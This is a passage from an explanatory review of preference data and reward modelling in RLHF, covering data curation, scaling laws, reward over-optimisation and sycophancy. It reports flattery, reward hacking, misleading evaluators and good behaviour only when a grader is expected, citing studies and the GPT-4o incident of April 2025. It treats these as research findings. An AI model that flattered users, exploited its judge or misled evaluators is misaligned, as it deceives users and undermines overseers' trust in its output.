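A simpler possibility is that StackExchange voters and chatbot users want partly different things. If so, collecting more votes only measures the voters' taste more precisely. An experiment in the Skywork project supports this. Liu and colleagues trained a separate judge on each of 39 public datasets or mixtures. The judge trained on 100,000 comparisons by Arena users predicted other Arena users' choices best, with 69.4% accuracy, but its average score over seven tests was well below those of the top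 judges.

Forum votes are still a useful starting point. When the researchers fine-tuned the 72B forum judge on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, it picked the better code 69.3% of the time on one test, compared with 60.8% for a model that had skipped the forum training. With 800,000 comparisons from another dataset, the forum training added only 1.3 points. It also raised accuracy in predicting Arena users' choices, by 1.9 points with the small dataset and 0.8 with the large one. Forum training therefore helps most when developers have few comparisons of the kind they care about.

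### How people and models sorted 40 million pairs

Liu and colleagues collected pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them contained text written by models. Fewer than 20 annotators checked a small share of the pairs. For each pair, a model first described the task, how controversial it was and what a good answer would need. Annotators then had to look up factual claims with a search engine, have a model run any code, and make the final decision themselves.

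These verified pairs guided eight rounds of curation. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on the verified ones. For every verified pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models then voted on the label for each retrieved pair, with verified pairs in their prompts as examples. The eight rounds covered fewer than a million pairs.

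The researchers checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. They used two reward models, the best one from the earlier rounds and another trained only on verified pairs, to find labels that looked wrong. They then used language models to recheck many of the doubtful pairs. In total, 26 million pairs passed.

The annotators labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, which is less than half a percent of the final dataset. At the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, their work cost between $10,000 and $70,000.

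Several experiments on an early version with 16 million pairs separate quantity from quality. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the dataset the researchers had started with. Curation made a large difference even in the first eight rounds, as these average test scores show:

| Treatment of the pairs | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
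| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The filtered sets contain fewer pairs, so their advantage can't come from quantity. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the curated mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding more good pairs still helped, and the largest gains came when the automatic stage added the most curated data.

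Careful checking seems to matter more than just having a person choose. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the judge's score by 0.4 points. They raised it by 1.1 points when they also had the model's description of the task, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools.

Liu and colleagues treated labels that a reward model rejected as mistakes and reversed them. Wang and colleagues also tried filtering forum pairs with a reward model, but they concluded that the filter selected pairs that matched the model's preferences and that votes contradicting the model were genuine human preferences. Their evidence was a judge trained on the pairs that the filter rejected most strongly. It scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so reversing all its verdicts would have scored 84.2%, about as much as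 training on the accepted pairs.

A human check on the Skywork data supports reversing labels. People agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models kept and with 92% of their reversals. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%. Most of the Skywork labels came from models, while the forum votes came from people, so both teams may be right about their own data. However, the Skywork annotators concentrated on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The researchers accept that their procedure may miss minority preferences, and the gains are weaker evidence on questions of taste.

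The good data also let a small judge compete with a much larger one. A 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 75.2 over seven tests, against 73.8 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, though it scored lower on two of them, RewardBench (90.3 to 95.1) and its harder successor (68.3 to 76.5). In the team's own comparison with human judgements, the small model agreed with people 71.0% of the time. GPT-4o, without special training, agreed 74.3% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model 81.2%.

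### Giving each comparison its own weight

Filtering either keeps a comparison or throws it away. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each one a weight w instead, so that the training loss becomes

loss = Σ wᵢ · (loss on comparison i).

Each training comparison starts with a weight of 1. The researchers train a judge, test it on a small set of trusted comparisons, and calculate how the test loss would have changed if each training comparison had counted slightly more. They lower the weights of comparisons that made the result worse, raise the weights of those that helped, and train again. A weight can fall to zero but not below, so this method never reverses a label.

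In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter judge was trained on 155,577 comparisons by Arena users and tested on science, mathematics and coding questions for which experts or programs had determined the better answer. With equal weights, the test loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing and equivalent to giving the better answer a 52% chance every time. With learned weights, the loss was 0.557, equivalent to a 57% chance.

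The method also made cheap AI labels useful. When the researchers added 110,000 comparisons labelled by Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 labelled by people, the equally weighted mixture did no better than the human comparisons alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source. Another test added comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, and weighting undid the damage in almost every case.

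The best results came from setting aside 250 of the trusted comparisons to choose the weights and adding the rest to the training data, rather than training on all of them. The researchers also used the small judge to learn a rule that predicts a comparison's weight from its text. The rule improved judges with up to 7 billion parameters, including on comparisons not used to learn the rule.

The weights can only be as good as the trusted set. If its labellers prefer confident answers to correct ones, the method will give more weight to training comparisons with the same fault.

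### How fast the benefit can grow

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement M comparisons can support, however cleverly a developer uses them. In their model, the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. The comparisons are chosen before anyone knows the prompt or the quality of the responses, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the reference model. Its average gain in true quality is then at most

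gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Ignoring constants, the gain grows like √min(log M, K). The proof establishes two separate limits, and the lower one applies.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. A policy that knows nothing about quality has an average gain of zero. A standard inequality about how far an average can move when a probability distribution changes gives, for every positive number t,

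gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Even someone who knew the exact quality of the relevant responses could only pick the best. The best of m draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which explains the logarithm. (The 1 in the formula allows for prompts with no relevant response in the data.)

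To show that a policy can get close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. 300,000 comparisons are enough for 774 responses. If the labels are perfect, they give a complete ranking, and the policy can draw about e^K relevant responses at random and pick the highest-ranked. If labellers make Bradley–Terry mistakes, the policy ranks responses by their share of wins. Because each response is in 773 comparisons, most of the mistakes cancel out. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

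The result also suggests that the optimisation budget K should grow roughly like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks the fall in real quality that Leo Gao and colleagues measured in 2023.

### From 600 comparisons to 300,000

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. A small assistant wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they divided these into 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the pairs.

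They then had each judge pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. For each judge, they recorded the highest true score it reached at any number of samples, and fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the results from ten dataset sizes. For the smallest judge with error-free labels, the share of the variation that each curve explained (R²) was:

| Assumed growth | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
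| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Reweighting the responses with the formula for the optimal policy, instead of picking the best one, gave almost the same results. With the two larger judges and error-free labels, √(log M) fitted slightly but significantly better than log M. Drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, lowered the fit of √(log M) to between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller judges. For the smallest judge, log M then fitted marginally better.

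The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weak evidence that they follow √(log M) rather than log M. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did if √(log M) is right, and 74% as much if log M is right.

The theoretical limit grows more slowly in relative terms. With p = 1 and a large enough KL budget, it is proportional to √log(1 + 2M). The logarithm is 13.3 at 300,000 comparisons and 17.9 at 30 million, so a hundredfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by about 16% (√(17.9/13.3) ≈ 1.16). Doubling the limit would take more than 10²² comparisons. These figures extrapolate far beyond the tested range, and they describe the most a policy could gain, while the fitted curves show what these judges achieved.

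Three features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real assistants. First, the researchers increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and part of the improvement may have come from seeing more kinds of question. Second, they used the true scores to find the best number of samples for each judge, which a developer can't do. Third, a model supplied every label and also defined the truth, so the labels could contain random errors but no shared bias. The law describes how closely a judge can match its labellers, but not whether the labellers were right.

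### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Suppose answer A is correct and short, and answer B is slightly wrong and long. Judged on content alone, A would score 0.4 points higher and win 60% of comparisons. But labellers also like long answers, which adds 0.6 to B's score, so A really wins only 45% of the time. If b is the size of this bias (15 percentage points), the average squared error in the estimate of A's proper win rate is about

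b² + 0.25/M.

The typical error is about 16 points with 100 comparisons and 15 with 10,000, because the extra comparisons remove almost all the random error but none of the bias. They also make the wrong conclusion more likely, since 100 comparisons would correctly have put A ahead about one time in seven.

More comparisons reduce the error from random mistakes. If every labeller occasionally clicks the wrong button, the measured win rates move towards 50%, but the better response stays ahead. More data can also correct a shortcut in the judge if the comparisons contradict it. For example, the forum judge at first favoured long replies more than the voters did, and the pairs in which a shorter reply had won gradually corrected this. But voters also tended to favour longer replies, and more votes of the same kind would not remove that preference from the judge.

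Other errors recur in every new batch, so collecting more comparisons doesn't remove them. Labellers who can't check a claim will keep rewarding confident mistakes, and one model labelling a million pairs will repeat its own biases. When the same two models write every pair, as in delta learning, the pairs always contain the same differences in style. Adding more pairs of the same kinds also doesn't fill the gaps in coverage that connectivity measures.

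Changing how the labels are made can reduce some of these errors. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models guided by similar human-verified pairs | 93% | 84% |

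People with access to models and search engines made the original labels, and this may favour the last method. Even so, people without those tools disagreed with the verified label on almost one in five objective questions. Collecting more of their labels would not have corrected mistakes they all made for the same reason.

To find out which kind of error dominates, a developer can train judges on, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million comparisons. The developer then tests each judge on ordinary comparisons held back from training and on a few thousand that experts have checked with full information. If accuracy rises on the ordinary comparisons but stalls on the checked ones as the training set grows, the judge is probably learning its labellers' mistakes, and better labels will help more than another million comparisons labelled the same way.

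## What happens when a model is optimised hard against learned preferences

A judge trained on comparisons learns its labellers' shared mistakes and makes its own errors on kinds of response they rarely compared. Weak optimisation does little harm, because the policy still writes mostly the kinds of response that the labellers compared. Strong optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score well only because the judge is wrong. Past some point the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human labellers in 2020, but measuring fully how quality changes as optimisation increases takes far more human labels than most research groups can afford.

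### A large judge in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost of human labelling by using a model instead. The researchers treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and held back the rest. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

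One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy judge picked the best of N responses:

| N | Response picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Choosing the response with the highest proxy score gave the right answer when there were ten responses, but an overrated one when there were a hundred. Results for a single question are erratic, as the pothole example shows, and the steady rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

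### Reading the two curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, because the gain in score at first grows roughly in proportion to it. The average gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The paper uses α and β for a and b, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. In both formulas, a sets how fast quality improves at first and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

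The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the formula gives a gain for every N. With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, it gives:

| N | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples, and drawing 60,000 gives less benefit than drawing 16.

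The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain reaches 1.79 at a KL of about 20, then falls to 1.1 at a KL of 80 and to zero at about 148. The constants are invented, so these figures don't show which method is better. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, which makes KL a poor scale for comparing them. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

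The best-of-N formula, chosen using results up to N = 1,000, also correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Two kinds of error explain the shape. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. If the noise has half the variance of true quality, that is two thirds of a point. Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't reverse it. For quality to fall, the judge must have learned a rule that stops working. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length when the policy starts writing answers longer than any in the data.

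Larger proxy judges and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Using a larger policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL.

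### Direct training has a peak too

DPO has no separate judge to exploit, but its results also rise and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used seven penalty strengths and three losses: DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO), and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches a fixed size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

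As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three losses. With weak penalties, the models often did best after a quarter of the data and got worse for the rest of the first pass. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the rise and fall is less certain than the pattern itself.

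Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to responses that appear in none of the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. The loss is lowest when these two have equal implicit rewards. A policy can achieve this by splitting its probability evenly between them, but also by giving almost all of it to the third, which nobody has judged. In a small simulation, all three losses moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

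During training with DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly both had almost no relation to the win rate. A developer therefore has to judge actual responses to find where the win rate peaks.

### When a KL penalty helps

The usual protection is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, it worked like early stopping. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but at any given distance its gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Its proxy score was higher, and so overstated quality by more. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Some developers have since dropped the penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples.

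In theory, the KL penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes a response overrated by at least M points with probability 1/M². For M = 1,000, that is one response in a million. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, at a KL of only 0.08. For M = 1,000,000, writing them once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain, and the KL falls to about 0.00015. The remaining responses haven't changed, so the policy is no better than before.

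If errors follow a bell curve, a KL divergence of 0.08 can raise the average error by at most 0.4 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the policy's true quality without limit.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" shows that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, an assistant can earn very high reward without giving better responses, even with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, which have light tails. They also ran an automated search for texts that the larger reward model overrates.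 Giving the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This failure therefore seems unlikely with these reward models. But the proof that optimisation is safe also requires errors to be unrelated to quality, and the researchers think real reward models violate this condition.

The KL penalty also penalises responses that the reference model rarely gives, but many faults, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, are already common in that model's responses. The penalty does little to prevent these.

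### How strongly labellers favour agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or sound judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In the existing human comparisons they analysed, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher. Optimising against the reward models sometimes made responses less truthful.

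A newer study suggests that labellers' taste for agreement is weaker and more reasonable than this makes it sound. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a model grade how far each response in three human datasets supported the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more supportive one, minus how often it was the less supportive one:

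| User's claim | Anthropic's dialogue data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for supportive responses came from cases where the user was right. In Arena, however, visitors clearly favoured support for mistaken moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values in five countries, slightly favoured responses that didn't support such claims. How much labellers favour flattery therefore depends largely on who they are and what they are judging. Even so, optimisation can turn a small preference in the data into a large one in the policy.

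### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the change in any behaviour. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this quantity.) Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Then

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

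where both the covariance and the average E use responses from the starting model. The proof takes one step. After reweighting, the average of g is E[g · exp(r/β)] / E[exp(r/β)], and subtracting E[g] leaves the covariance on top.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 40% of the starting model's responses agree with it. The judge gives these a score of 1.0 and gives corrections 0.5, and β is 0.5. The weights are then e² = 7.39 for agreement and e¹ = 2.72 for correction, and the calculation is:

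- average weight: 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 2.72 = 4.59
- covariance: 0.4 × 7.39 − 0.4 × 4.59 = 1.12
- change: 1.12/4.59 = 0.24

Agreement rises from 40% to 64%. The KL divergence of this change is only 0.12, so a limit on KL would hardly notice it.

A reward gap of half a point means that labellers prefer the agreeing response 62% of the time. At β = 0.1, that gap raises the model's rate of agreement from 40% to 99%. If labellers chose the agreeing response in only 55% of such pairs, the rate would still rise from 40% to 83%.

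Shapira and colleagues note that the shift nearly vanishes if the starting model is so confident of the facts that it almost never agrees. But this protection weakens as β falls. With the same half-point gap, agreement rises from 1% to only 2.7% at β = 0.5, but to 60% at β = 0.1.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change, because the result depends more on the highest scores than on the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, and agreeing responses score 0 except for one in a hundred, which is so persuasive that it scores 3. Corrections score far better on average. If 40% of the starting model's responses agree, best-of-16 lowers agreement to about 6%, since a batch of 16 rarely contains one of the persuasive responses. Best-of-1,000 raises agreement to about 98%, since a batch of 1,000 almost always contains one.

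To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a wrong suggestion or an "Are you sure?" challenge to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored them. The responses endorsing the mistake scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N made the policy more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the rest. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it started from.

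Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = β · log(average of exp(r/β) for agreement / average of exp(r/β) for correction),

or zero if this is negative. In the worked example, λ is 0.5 × log(7.39/2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest in KL to the ordinary optimum, so it should sacrifice as little as possible of what training gained.

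They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), where subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty also requires a detector that can recognise false beliefs and agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a claim through what it leaves out. The penalty only restores the starting model's rate of agreeing with a mistaken user, which is still 40% in this example.

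Replacing human labellers with a model doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make a judge model favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Written criteria can evidently reward sycophancy too, though the effect was modest and came from one small model and values selected to produce it.

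### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

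The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

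The tests before release didn't catch the sycophancy. The new version scored well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it responded well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when other measures look good.

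This fits the theory well, but OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't publish results for a model trained without the new signal. The problem with its testing is clearer, since OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to help decide whether to release it. A flaw that users liked could therefore pass both stages.

### People preferred the models that flattered them

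In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much people like flattery and how it affects them. They first compared 11 widely used models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

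In three experiments with 2,405 people, participants either imagined being in such a dispute and read one reply, or discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight turns. Some received responses that affirmed their behaviour and others received responses that criticised it. The affirmed group differed from the criticised group as follows:

| Measure | Difference in the affirmed group |
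|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% to 62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% to 28% lower |
| Rating of response quality | 9% to 15% higher |
| Trust in the adviser's ability and morals | 6% to 9% higher in two of the experiments |
| Willingness to return with similar questions | 13% higher in two of the experiments |

The live conversations, which are closest to ordinary use, had the smallest effects on people's judgement. Even there, participants rated the flattering model more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical responses from the model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

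The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. All participants lived in the United States. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, but developers do train on this kind of data, and a judge that predicted the ratings perfectly would score the worse adviser higher.

### Long answers and convincing mistakes

Length is the simplest example of the same problem. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would be better. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained much more of DPO's implicit reward in weaker models and under tighter KL limits. They suspect that a model with little capacity to spare relies on the simplest available feature.

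Penalising length improved the length-corrected win rates of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the model did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL. Quality still rose and then fell, so length was evidently not the only feature the policy could exploit. The penalty may even have made over-optimisation worse.

Confident mistakes are harder to deal with because labellers may not notice them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing these evaluators but not at giving correct answers. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programming problems. Evaluators need more time, better tools or someone else's verified answers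 to catch these mistakes, which a penalty for agreement or length wouldn't address.

### What the general remedies recover

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) divides existing remedies into stronger judges and limits on how the policy may change. It proposes combining the two by measuring the policy's drift in a compressed representation inside the judge. This restricts the policy's choice of words less than a token-by-token KL penalty does.

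Early stopping is the simplest way to limit optimisation. It can prevent all the loss in true quality after the peak, but it can't raise the peak. In the best-of-N table above, stopping at 148 samples instead of 60,000 avoids a loss of 0.34 points. Finding the peak is difficult because it requires judging true quality during training. Aouad and colleagues' theoretical √(min log M, K) law implies that the safe distance grows only slowly with the number of comparisons.

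Fresh comparisons can raise the peak. Gao and colleagues calculate what should happen if a developer retrains the judge k times along the way. Each round covers a distance of d/k, and adding the gains from all the rounds gives

gain = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and a KL of 80, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.1 to 6.1. The 6.1 is probably far too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that every new judge is as good as the first. The researchers tested neither assumption. The formula must also stop holding when the rounds become very short. Fresh comparisons help because they expose the judge to the policy's latest responses, so they don't correct a preference that labellers express in every round.

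Developers can train an ensemble of several judges on the same comparisons and trust a high score only when the judges agree. If three judges score a response 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2, a cautious developer uses 0.2. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles almost eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-N in an experiment modelled on Gao's. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because the judges often make similar mistakes. If all the labellers like flattery, all three judges will score it highly, and comparing their scores won't reveal the problem.

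Fixing errors that come from the labels requires better labels, which greatly improved the judge in the Skywork project. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend choosing more representative annotators and reweighting the comparisons so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting. The difference between Arena and Community Alignment suggests this could matter a great deal. But the Skywork results come from tests of the judge, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced comparisons, so neither project shows how much real quality a hard-optimised policy would regain.

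### Testing a remedy under stronger optimisation

A remedy that works at one level of optimisation may only delay the decline in quality. If it halves b in the best-of-N example, from 0.25 to 0.125, the gain at N = 148 rises from 1.0 to 1.5. This improvement doesn't show that the problem is solved, because quality still falls after a new peak at a KL of 16. Reaching that peak with best-of-N would take about 24 million samples per prompt. To see whether quality eventually falls, a developer would have to train the policy well past the old peak, probably with reinforcement learning.

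Convincing evidence that a remedy works would be a pair of curves, with and without it, showing how true quality changes as optimisation increases. The developer should fit the curve with the remedy to weaker runs and use it to predict the results of stronger runs in advance, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-N. The remedy should also work with more than one optimisation method. Because KL isn't comparable between methods, the developer should also plot true quality against the proxy score.

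Whoever measures true quality must be able to see what the original labellers missed. For factual questions, experts with search tools and plenty of time could do this. For personal advice, researchers could ask people weeks later whether it had helped, since people in the *Science* study favoured flattery when they gave ratings straight after the conversation. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons would be a poor test, because it would probably share the first one's errors.

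If a developer adds an agreement detector to the reward, the policy also trains against that detector and could learn to fool it without anyone noticing, so a different detector or a human reader must check the results. Averages can also hide rare failures. In the example with rare persuasive responses, a test at N = 16 would show sycophancy falling from 40% to 6%, and only a much larger N would reveal the danger. Before a long training run, developers can look for such cases with little effort by reading the highest-scoring responses from very large samples.

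Even a remedy that passes these tests might fail with a more capable model. Gao and colleagues warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for policies that can. For instance, a policy that has learned to seek reward might behave well only where it expects a grader to reward it.

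## Whether the trained behaviour holds beyond the examples

Suppose labellers reliably prefer answers that point out a real mistake in a user's business plan. A policy trained on their choices could learn to look for mistakes, as the developers wanted. It could instead learn a pattern of wording, such as a compliment followed by a paragraph that begins with "However". Or it could learn to work out what its grader (the labeller, reward model or program that scores its responses) likes and produce that. All three can lead to the same responses and scores on the training prompts, so developers can't tell from the scores which one the policy learned.

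The difference appears on prompts outside the training examples. Given a sound plan, a policy that learned the form of criticism will still add a sentence beginning "However". A policy that learned to score well with its grader will criticise the plan if it predicts that criticism will score well, and may not check the plan at all if it detects no sign of a grader. Real models probably learn a mixture, which may differ between chat and programming.

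### Copying the style of a stronger model

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) is the best-known warning that a model can learn the style of good responses without becoming more accurate. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses, and human raters thought the models' responses were about as good as ChatGPT's own. But the models showed little or no improvement on tests of factual accuracy, except on the kinds of question that the examples covered closely. A model can pick up a confident tone from examples on any subject, but the only facts it can learn from them are those they contain.

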